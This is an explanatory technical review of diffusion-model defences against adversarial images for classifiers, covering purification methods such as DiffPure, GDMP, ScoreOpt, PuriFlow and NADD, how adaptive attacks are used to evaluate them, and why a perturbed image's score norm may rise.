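# Diffusion models against adversarial images: purification, detection and the score norm as a warning signal

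## What are adversarial perturbations, diffusion models and scores?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would not notice anything wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to the eye, but the network labels only one of them correctly.

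A diffusion model is a generative neural network that learns to remove noise from images. It can produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise repeatedly. Adversarial changes also contaminate an image, so researchers have used diffusion models to clean suspicious images before classification and to detect adversarial ones. Both uses rely on the score, which for any image is an arrow pointing towards more probable images. The arrow's length is the score norm, and researchers have built several defences in the hope that it is larger for adversarial images than for natural ones.

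### Perturbations and budgets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Maximising the network's prediction error produced the change, which could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss (its training error) responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the classifier GoogLeNet's output.

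An adversarial example x′ = x + δ is a natural image x plus an adversarial perturbation δ. The attacker may choose any δ whose size stays within a perturbation budget ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ.

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ budget, 8/255, therefore lets every value move by eight levels, or about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in all. An attack that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74, which is the maximum within that ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn just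 one pixel from black to white (a length of √3, about 1.73) and leave the rest of the image alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. With 3,072 values, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by about 0.17. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of their one-step attack is decent evidence for this. The harm from an adversarial perturbation therefore depends much more on its direction than its size, unlike the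 effect of the random noise that diffusion models learn to remove.

### Adversarial training, purification and detection

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) defines the ideal as choosing the classifier's parameters to minimise the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, averaged over the training images. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly, so developers generate adversarial examples with a particular attack and train on those. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one type of network's error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained this way may still be vulnerable to attacks that were not used in its training.

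Purification puts a generative model, the purifier, in front of an unchanged classifier. The purifier processes every input, and the classifier labels the result. As Yoon and colleagues note, the purifier is usually trained independently of the classifier and does not necessarily need class labels, so one purifier can serve several classifiers. DiffPure is the best-known purification method that uses a diffusion model. However, a purifier also alters natural images and can remove detail that the classifier needs.

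A detector, by contrast, decides whether an input is adversarial, and the system refuses the inputs it flags. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, favour detection partly because it barely reduces accuracy on natural images, whereas adversarial training is resource-intensive and degrades performance. However, a detector does not recover the right label, and it rejects some natural images by mistake. How many it rejects depends on the detection threshold its operator sets.

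### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

Most of the defences in this field build on the design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced, usually abbreviated DDPM. It has two halves. The forward process involves no learning: it takes a natural image x₀ and, over T = 1,000 timesteps, shrinks it slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise at each one. A fixed schedule of small numbers βₜ, rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, sets the amount. Because sums of independent Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one can jump straight to any timestep:

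xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z, where ᾱₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₜ)

Here z is an array of independent standard Gaussian values, one for each pixel value. Diffusion papers write it as ε, which papers on attacks use for the budget. The schedule of Ho and colleagues gives the following mixtures.

| Timestep t | Multiplier on the image, √ᾱₜ | Standard deviation of the noise, √(1 − ᾱₜ) |
|---|---|---|
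| 10 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.947 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

These figures assume pixel values from −1 to 1, as in Ho and colleagues. Lengths on that scale are twice what they are on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255. This conversion is easy to overlook when comparing an attack with a noise level.

The reverse process is the part that learns. In training, the developer draws an image, a timestep and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network the noised image xₜ together with t. The network outputs a guess ẑ(xₜ, t) at the noise, and training reduces the squared error ‖z − ẑ(xₜ, t)‖². To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise at t = 1,000 and applies, down to t = 1, the step

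xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ẑ(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · (fresh noise)

Each step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and undoes the shrinking. Every step except the last then adds a little randomness of size σₜ. The process can also start part-way, from a noised version of a particular image, and diffusion purification relies on this.

### The score

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) took a different approach to generation, based on the score. If p(x) is the probability density of natural images, which is high for arrays of pixel values that look like photographs and very low for nearly all others, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ₓ log p(x). It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which log p rises as that value rises. For a Gaussian density with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the score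 is −(x − μ)/σ², which points towards the centre and gets longer as x moves away from it.

The score is useful because it avoids the need to compute a normalizing constant. A model of p(x) itself needs this constant so that it integrates to one over all possible images, but computing it is intractable for data as complex as photographs. Taking the logarithm of p(x) turns the constant into an added term, which disappears when we take the gradient with respect to x.

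Song and Ermon identified two obstacles to estimating the score. First, natural images seem to fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of pixel arrays, and a density confined to such a part has no well-defined score in the full space. When they trained a network on raw CIFAR-10 images, its loss fell and then fluctuated irregularly. After they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, almost invisible to the eye, the loss converged. Second, improbable regions contain few or no training images, so the network has little to learn from there. In a toy experiment with two clusters of points in a plane, their score estimate was reliable only close to the clusters. The second obstacle makes it harder to measure how improbable an unusual input is.

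To address both problems, they added noise at many levels and trained one network to estimate the score at every level. A diffusion model therefore provides the score of noised images, ∇ₓ log pₜ(x), where pₜ is the density of natural images after noising to timestep t. At small t, this is close to the score of the natural images themselves. At large t, the noise hides the detail, and the score points mostly towards the overall average.

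### Denoising score matching

To train a score network one needs something to compare its output with, and the true score is unknown. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent proposed in 2011, gets round this. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give a full account, and the simplest case is a noised image x̃ = x + σz. Although nobody knows the score of the noised density at x̃, the score of x̃ given the particular x that produced it is just that of a Gaussian centred on x:

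∇ log p(x̃ | x) = (x − x̃)/σ² = −z/σ

We know z because we add the noise ourselves, so we can compute the target −z/σ directly. Training minimises the average of ‖s(x̃, σ) + z/σ‖², where s is the score network.

Fitting the score for one known image at a time yields the score of the whole noised density. Many clean images could have produced the same x̃, and the network receives only x̃, so the output that minimises squared error is the average of the targets, ∇ log p(x̃ | x), over those images, weighted by how probable each is given x̃. Writing the noised density as p(x̃) = ∫ p(x̃ | x) p(x) dx, taking the gradient and dividing by p(x̃) shows that this average equals the density's score. Lai and colleagues also show that the practical loss differs from the ideal one, which compares the network with the true score, only by a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters.

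The result also explains the word "denoising". If the target is (x − x̃)/σ², then a step of size σ² along the learned score should lead from x̃ back to x. More exactly, by a result called Tweedie's formula,

average clean image given x̃ = x̃ + σ² · ∇ log p(x̃)

The word "average" matters, since with heavy noise many clean images remain plausible and their average is a blur.

Now compare the two training tasks. The DDPM network predicts z. The score network predicts −z divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In DDPM's notation, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) writes it,

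s(xₜ, t) = −ẑ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

So anyone with a trained DDPM network already has a score network, after a change of sign and one division. The losses match as well: multiplying the squared error of the score by 1 − ᾱₜ gives exactly the squared error of the predicted noise. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, rewrote DDPM's loss in this form and placed both methods in one framework, in which noise accumulates continuously over time. The equation that runs the process backwards is

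dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw

where f and g describe the chosen noising process and dw stands for random noise. The score is the only term that has to come from data.

### The score norm and its noise level

The score norm is the Euclidean length of the estimated score, ‖s(x, t)‖₂. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, interpret it as a measure of how far an input deviates from clean data, with larger norms in less probable regions.

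The norm depends on both the image and the noise level given to the network. Song and Ermon observed that in well-trained networks it is roughly proportional to 1/σ, because the formula above divides by √(1 − ᾱₜ). For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise z has a length of about √3072, or 55. The training target for the score therefore has a length of about 1,270 at t = 10, 173 at t = 100 and 58 at t = 500, a more than twentyfold drop with no change to the image. A score norm of 200 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the noise level. Two norms are comparable only if the images have the same number of pixels and the same pixel scale, and the norms are either taken at the same noise level or each multiplied by the standard deviation of its noise.

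The timestep given to the network need not match the noise actually present in the image. Sun and colleagues pass in the input unchanged, with a reference timestep they choose. Zhang and colleagues first add the noise that corresponds to the timestep. Yoon and colleagues use a network that doesn't take the noise level as input, and divide its output by σ to get the score for a given level. All three groups would call the result a score, but values from one method can't be substituted for values from another.

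### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within the budget. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause misclassification, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

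Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only observe inputs and outputs or reuse examples that fool another network. When a purifier or detector is added, the attacker may or may not know about that defence too. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers with no knowledge of the detector, limited knowledge (its general type, for example) and perfect knowledge. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. A white-box attack on the classifier alone ignores the defence, so it may be a less severe test than it sounds.

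Four names recur in the experiments:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient sign step many times with a small step size and, after each step, moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.
- Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with defences that use randomness, as diffusion-based purifiers do, by averaging the gradient over many random runs. It is a way of computing gradients, which the attacker then feeds to an attack such as PGD.
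- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients backwards. For a denoising step the substitute can often be the identity function, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which amounts to pretending that the step leaves the image unchanged.
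- AutoAttack is a fixed bundle of attacks, four in its standard version, that needs no hand-tuning. It includes forms of Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adapts its own step size, and an image counts as robust only if every attack in the bundle fails on it.

A detector typically assigns each input a number, with higher values meaning more suspicious, and flags everything above the detection threshold. The usual summary of its performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the share of natural inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input above a random natural one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't determine how many natural images a deployed system would reject, because that depends on the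 threshold. Like robust accuracy, it measures performance against one attack at a time, so a high AUROC against PGD on the bare classifier is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who also tries to keep the detector's number low.

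## How do diffusion models remove an adversarial perturbation?

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, but adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian. Purification methods therefore add enough Gaussian noise to overwhelm the perturbation, then have the model remove both. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called DiffPure, which most later methods modify.

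### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure uses an already trained diffusion model as the purifier and handles every input x′ in three steps:

1. Add noise in a single jump, up to a chosen timestep t*, the purification noise level.
2. Run the reverse process from t* down to 0.
3. Give the result, x̂, to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues measure time from 0 to 1, so t* = 0.1 corresponds to timestep 100 of 1,000. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255, while the perturbation in a standard CIFAR-10 test changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels. Because both the added noise and the reverse steps are random, two runs on the same input give different images.

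### Clean and adversarial images draw together

Nie and colleagues justify the first step with a theorem. Let pₜ be the distribution of natural images after noising to time t, and qₜ the distribution of adversarial images after the same noising. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D(pₜ‖qₜ) measures how different the two are, and is zero only if they are identical. The theorem states that it falls as t increases, at the rate

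dD(pₜ‖qₜ)/dt = −½ g(t)² · average of ‖∇ log pₜ(x) − ∇ log qₜ(x)‖²

where g(t) is the strength of the noising and the average runs over x drawn from pₜ. The quantity on the right is the squared difference between the two scores, so the distributions keep approaching each other for as long as their scores differ. The same reverse process then acts on both, and it cannot make them more different than they were after noising.

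The theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks, but not that it is small at a usable noise level. A calculation for one CIFAR-10 image suggests that it often isn't. A perturbation that uses the whole budget of 8/255 has a length of about 3.5 when pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1. At t* = 0.1, the noise on each pixel value is about five times as large as the perturbation, but random noise mostly cancels when summed along a fixed pattern. In the direction of the perturbation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the perturbation shifts the image by 3.3, about ten times as much. Someone who knew the image and the perturbation could still easily tell whether the perturbation was present. The noise becomes about as large as the shift only near t = 0.5, where the image has shrunk to 28% of its original strength.

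At the noise levels DiffPure uses, noise alone does not erase a full-sized perturbation. The defense also depends heavily on the reverse process, which produces a natural-looking image in which the perturbation no longer has its effect.

### The distance between the purified and the clean image

A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With a chosen high probability,

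‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(exp(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here γ is half the total of the noise schedule up to t*, so it starts at zero and grows with t*. C₁ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability. C₂ is twice the largest score norm the network can output. The three terms are the perturbation, the random noise from both processes, and the distance the score moves the image.

The last two terms grow with t*, so Nie and colleagues reasonably conclude that t* should be small. But the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where purification does nothing and the distance is exactly ‖δ‖, so it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. The bound is also very loose, because the proof adds up the lengths of the movements, while in practice the movement due to the score cancels much of the noise. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the noise term alone exceeds 26, while ‖δ‖ is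 at most 3.5.

### Too little noise or too much

t* must be large enough for the added noise to drown out the perturbation, but if it is too large, the reverse process has to fill in missing detail that may belong to another class. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) shows that diffusion purification can cause errors even on unattacked photographs, with the classifier labelling a bubble as an obelisk and a terrapin as a mud turtle.

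When Nie and colleagues increased t* on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) varied the noise from 30 to 300 timesteps and also found that standard accuracy fell continuously while robust accuracy rose at first. Larger perturbations need more noise, so the best level depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues chose the following levels and reported these accuracies against AutoAttack.

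| Images and classifier | Budget | t* | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.15 | 67.8% | 40.9% |

DiffPure's original robust accuracy was 70.6%, while the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison reached 65.2%. In another test, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% robust accuracy against those attacks but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the image. DiffPure reached 70.0% and 55.0%, using t* = 0.125 for both. These results are now outdated, because Lee and Kim computed the attacker's gradients more accurately in 2023 and the 70.6% fell to 46.8% under their PGD attack.

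The right t* also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.4 and 0.5 to protect a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits, and its standard accuracy was still about 94%. Presumably glasses are a large enough feature to survive noise that would ruin a CIFAR-10 image. Nie and colleagues had no general rule for setting t* and used a single value for all images in a test.

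### Guidance towards the input

If the reverse process tends to drift away from the original content, one remedy is to pull it back. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, proposed this under the name GDMP. The clean image is unavailable, but the attacked one is nearly identical to it in pixel values, so GDMP uses the attacked image as a guide. At each reverse step it noises x′ to the current timestep, measures the distance D between that and the partly cleaned image, and shifts the mean of the next step by

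−s · Σ · ∇D

where Σ is the variance of the step and s, the guidance scale, sets the strength of the pull. D is either the mean squared difference between the pixels or the negative of a standard index of structural similarity.

The guide contains the perturbation, and Wang, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that too large an s restores it. They make s vary with the timestep. They reported 90.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but Lee and Kim later measured 24.1% using gradients that took the purifier into account. According to Sun and colleagues, Lee and Kim also compared three types of guidance with no guidance and found that GDMP was most robust without any. Guidance towards the input therefore seems to have been a mistake in this form, although it helps to preserve content.

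Later methods changed the guide. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) argues that an attacked guide sends the whole reverse path in the wrong direction, and tries to imitate the path a clean guide would have produced. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) adds guidance from a classifier that is robust to attacks. However, a classifier used as a guide has to classify an image that still contains the perturbation, and if it gets the class wrong, it steers the image towards that wrong class.

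### Several runs in place of one

GDMP also repeats the whole procedure. Wang, Lyu and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation that survives one run may not survive the next, so several runs with moderate noise could replace one run with heavy noise. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 supported this up to a point. With more runs than that, accuracy fell because each run moves the image a little further from the original. Sun and colleagues list the settings as four runs of 36 timesteps against PGD, two runs of 50 against the adaptive BPDA attack with EOT, and one run of 45 on ImageNet.

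Lee and Kim kept the repetition, dropped the guidance and raised the noise level from run to run. Their method, which uses eight runs on ImageNet, improved robustness but was slow. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) measured it in *NADD* at 47 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics processor, compared with about 4 seconds for DiffPure.

### Optimising the image with the score

The reverse process is slow because it has to pass through the noise levels in order. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, abandoned it. Their method, ScoreOpt, starts from the attacked image and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent on a loss that the diffusion model supplies. (An earlier method, ADP, also moves the image along the score directly.)

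The loss uses Tweedie's formula as a one-step denoiser, D. ScoreOpt adds noise σz to the current image x, denoises it in one step, and measures how far the result is from x:

‖D(x + σz) − x‖²

Up to a factor that depends on the noise level, this is the loss used to train the diffusion model, but here the image is updated instead of the network. A low value means that the network predicts the noise added to x well, which is typical of natural images. Each iteration draws a random noise level from a fairly low range.

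Used alone, this loss has the same defect as too large a t*. With enough iterations, the image moves to a highly probable picture that has lost its own content, and both standard and robust accuracy fall. Adding a penalty on the distance from x′ preserves the content but also the perturbation, much as in GDMP. Zhang, Luo and Zhang instead penalise the distance between the denoised versions of the two images:

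‖D(x + σz₁) − D(x′ + σz₂)‖²

Denoising x′ before the comparison should remove most of the perturbation, so the pull towards the input no longer includes all of it. With this term, both accuracies levelled off as the iterations continued.

Five iterations took 0.36 seconds per image, compared with 3.3 seconds for 100 ordinary denoising steps. Under PGD with EOT on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Luo and Zhang reported 67.7% robust accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, while Park and colleagues later measured 59.4% with a classifier of the same size. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DiffPure's robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT rose from 40.0% with one denoising step to 47.7% with ten, but 80 steps gave no further gain, which casts doubt on the value of long reverse processes in general.

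### Super-resolution before diffusion

Park and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that the score network was not trained on noised adversarial images. A perturbation that barely changes the pixels can greatly change the features a network computes from them, so the score network's estimate of the way back to the clean image may be wrong from the start. Their method, PuriFlow, repairs some of the damage before running DiffPure. It doubles the image's width and height with a super-resolution network, trained to add plausible detail to small images, and then shrinks the image to its original size.

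One study tested what diffusion and super-resolution each contribute by comparing features of the purified and original images at several depths of another network, VGG-19. Diffusion restored the deeper features but did poorly on the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and adding more noise didn't fix this. Super-resolution did better on the early layers, and combining the two did better than diffusion alone at every depth.

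The gain is large when the attacker targets only the classifier. On ImageNet with very light noise (timestep 10), a ResNet-50 had 30.7% robust accuracy with super-resolution alone, 38.4% with diffusion alone and 49.9% with both. Using both took an extra hundredth of a second per image. Against DiffAttack, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, PuriFlow reached 43.8% and DiffPure 28.1%. Park and colleagues also argue geometrically that super-resolution moves a damaged image closer to natural images, but their argument assumes an ideal super-resolution network, so the measurements are better evidence for the method.

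### NADD and much heavier noise

In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence (NADD), which adds much more noise than earlier methods that kept it low. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 without scaling down the image's pixel values. On the same scale, DiffPure's noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so NADD uses nearly fifty times as much and leaves hardly any of the original image visible.

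NADD has to recover the content from the input, so it uses guidance. At each reverse step, it takes a weighted average of the denoising direction and a direction towards a target. The target is the input plus a random displacement whose length is between κ_min and κ_max. Nguyen and colleagues call this the ring proximity correction because the target lies in a ring around the input, near enough to keep the content but far enough away to avoid rebuilding the perturbation. The weight on the target falls as the noise decreases, and the correction stops at a chosen noise level. NADD can also inject extra noise at each reverse step.

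In NADD's ablations, which varied one component at a time, robust accuracy fell almost to zero when the correction continued to the very end, because the process rebuilt the perturbation. This is the clearest evidence of what was wrong with GDMP's guidance. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it was best to stop the correction at a noise level of about 0.585 and let the model denoise freely from there. That is somewhat more noise than DiffPure adds, so the last part of NADD resembles a DiffPure run and probably removes much of the perturbation. Robust accuracy also rose as the initial noise was increased to 16, then declined, while standard accuracy changed little.

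The ring has weaker support from theory than from experiments. With suitable weights, the purified image stays within κ_max of the input with high probability, but it is guaranteed to stay at least κ_min away with a probability of only 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps. For the 29 steps that NADD uses on ImageNet, this probability is about 0.7%.

On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.2% robust accuracy against AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, compared with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's eight runs and 38.7% for DiffPure. It took only 1.08 seconds per image, mainly because it uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs far fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, it reached 59.5%, better than the two older purifiers but below the 65% to 66% of adversarially trained classifiers of the same size.

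### Explanation 1: projection onto natural images

Researchers agree that purification restores many correct labels but give different reasons why. The usual explanation is that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the thin surface, or manifold, of natural images, and purification brings it back by moving it towards higher probability density. *NAPPure* (2025) describes this as the idea common to typical purification methods.

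Mathematically, one-step denoising acts as an orthogonal projection if the manifold is nearly flat around the image and the score network is accurate. It removes the part of a displacement that is perpendicular to the manifold and keeps the part that lies along it. Park and colleagues use this result but point out that the projection may be inaccurate for an image that was not on the manifold to begin with, because the network was trained on noised natural images.

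Two experiments suggest that climbing to the manifold isn't a sufficient explanation, because an image can arrive at the wrong place on it. Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's two processes with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly follows the score of nearly noiseless images and adds a little randomness. With the same diffusion model and the best settings they could find, robust accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 70.6% for DiffPure. Running ScoreOpt's plain loss for a long time also reduced accuracy, even though the images became more probable.

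Purified images also don't land on a single point near the original. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) plots 100 purified versions each of clean and attacked images in two dimensions. The purified versions spread much further than the distance between the clean and the attacked image, and the two groups overlap more as the noise level rises. This fits the theorem that the distributions move closer together, but purification returns images less precisely than a projection would. Park and colleagues likewise report that purified images often differ more from the originals than the adversarial images do.

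### Explanation 2: smoothing that redirects the perturbation

Perhaps, then, a purifier doesn't undo the perturbation at all, and only turns it into some other change that the classifier tolerates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tried to map this in July 2026. They purified an image ten times and averaged the results to get a baseline. They then added five different random patterns of ±16/255 to the image, purified each of these ten times, and compared the averages with the baseline. Each location in the image received one of three labels:

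- Purified: the output stayed within 2/255 of the baseline for all five patterns.
- Smooth: the output changed by more than that every time and always in the same direction, although the added patterns had pushed in both directions.
- Sensitive: anything else, meaning that the output still depended on the perturbation.

Many locations were smooth and fewer were purified. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often suppresses or redirects it. They also mapped how the purifiers change a clean image. Simple filters and JPEG compression left it nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes even though it had no perturbation to remove.

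The second finding is straightforward and agrees with the spoiled bubble and terrapin, but the first needs more caution. The patterns were random, not adversarial, and an average of ten runs still contains some randomness. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so an error in it would look like a change in a constant direction, and the location would count as smooth. Such errors could account for part of the smooth area for the diffusion purifiers, which are random, but not for a deterministic filter.

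An experiment by Park and colleagues also supports this explanation. They applied super-resolution to adversarial images up to three times, without any diffusion. Each round moved the images further from the originals in pixel values, yet the images became easier to classify correctly, with the classifier's loss on the correct label falling and then levelling off.

### Explanation 3: randomness

An attacker who knows the purifier has to find one perturbation that works for most of its random outcomes, so randomness might protect the classifier even if each run cleans the image poorly. The most direct evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who kept the diffusion model, the added noise and t* = 0.1, but replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one that leads to the same distribution of images. Standard accuracy rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, while robust accuracy fell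 from 70.6% to 39.9%.

The random version may have scored higher because fresh noise during the reverse process disrupts the perturbation further, or only because it makes the attacker's gradients less accurate. Lee and Kim's stronger attack removed 24 points from the random version's score, so part of the 31-point difference probably came from weak gradients. More randomness isn't always better. When Nie and colleagues drew t* at random, it did not consistently help. In NADD, extra noise in the reverse steps clearly improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, but for ℓ2 attacks the benefit was smaller and soon reversed.

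A perturbation designed without regard to the purifier is evidently fragile, and almost any processing that disturbs its exact pattern removes most of its effect. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues on ImageNet-type images, a PGD attack on the bare classifier with a budget of 4/255 always succeeded. The same adversarial images succeeded in 6.0% of cases after DiffPure, 19.4% after heavy JPEG compression and 31.4% after a simple averaging filter. Neither JPEG compression nor the filter involves randomness or a model of natural images. Randomness can't explain why purification works against an attacker who is unaware of it, since such an attacker never computes gradients through the purifier.

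## Why would a perturbed image have a larger score norm?

A large score norm is a sign of tampering if three claims hold: natural images lie where the probability density is high, an adversarial perturbation moves an image away from there, and the score norm grows as the image moves further away. Each claim holds only under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues took a low norm as a sign that an image is close to the high-density areas of natural data. Yoon and colleagues assumed that the density near any image resembles a Gaussian with some centre μ, under which the score shrinks to zero as the image approaches μ.

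### The score and the distance to natural images

The claim about distance has the firmest support. Suppose natural images fill a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the space of pixel arrays. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, showed that for a point x near the surface and a small amount of noise σ,

log p_σ(x) ≈ −dist(x)² / (2σ²) + log p(x̄) + (terms for the noise level and the surface's curvature)

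Here dist(x) is the distance from x to the surface, x̄ is the nearest point on it, and p(x̄) is the density of natural images there. As σ shrinks, the first term dominates. Its gradient points from x to x̄ and has length dist(x)/σ², so at low noise the score norm grows in proportion to the distance.

However, this norm carries very little information about how common an image is among natural ones. Information about the distance is stronger than information about p(x̄) by a factor of order 1/σ², which is 400 at σ = 0.05. The norm would miss a perturbation that moves an image along the surface, turning one plausible photograph into another, because the distance stays the same. The result also requires a nearly exact score at low noise, which Li and colleagues note is notoriously difficult to learn. But they also show that a network can recover the surface with much larger errors than it can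 recover the density.

### A Gaussian example

A simple model predicts the size of the effect. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and add noise σz to a natural image x with d pixel values, where z is standard Gaussian. Assume that natural images vary by much less than σ in nearly all of the d directions. Near x, the density of noised images is then close to a Gaussian with centre x and standard deviation σ, so the score of the noised image is −z/σ and its squared norm is ‖z‖²/σ². ‖z‖² is the sum of d squared standard Gaussian values, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The squared score norm of a natural image therefore has mean d/σ² and standard deviation √(2d)/σ².

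Now add a perturbation δ to the image before the noise. The score becomes −(δ + σz)/σ², and its squared norm is

‖z‖²/σ² + 2(δ · z)/σ³ + ‖δ‖²/σ⁴

The middle term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to point along δ as against it. The perturbation therefore raises the average by ‖δ‖²/σ⁴. Dividing by the natural standard deviation gives

shift = ‖δ‖² / (σ² √(2d))

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, and a perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 has ‖δ‖² ≈ 3.02. The table gives the results, along with the DDPM timestep with about the same noise-to-image ratio. The AUROC is calculated by treating both sets of squared norms as normally distributed and including the extra spread from the middle term.

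| Noise σ | Timestep | Rise in the typical norm | Shift, in natural standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27 | 18% | 15 | above 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 58 | 4.8% | 3.9 | 0.995 |
| 0.17 | 100 | 1.7% | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 145 | 0.8% | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The signal fades because the length of the added noise varies randomly. At σ = 0.17, DiffPure's usual level for CIFAR-10, the squared length of the noise averages about 89 and varies from draw to draw by about 2.3, while the perturbation adds only 3. Doubling σ makes this variation four times as large, but the perturbation stays the same.

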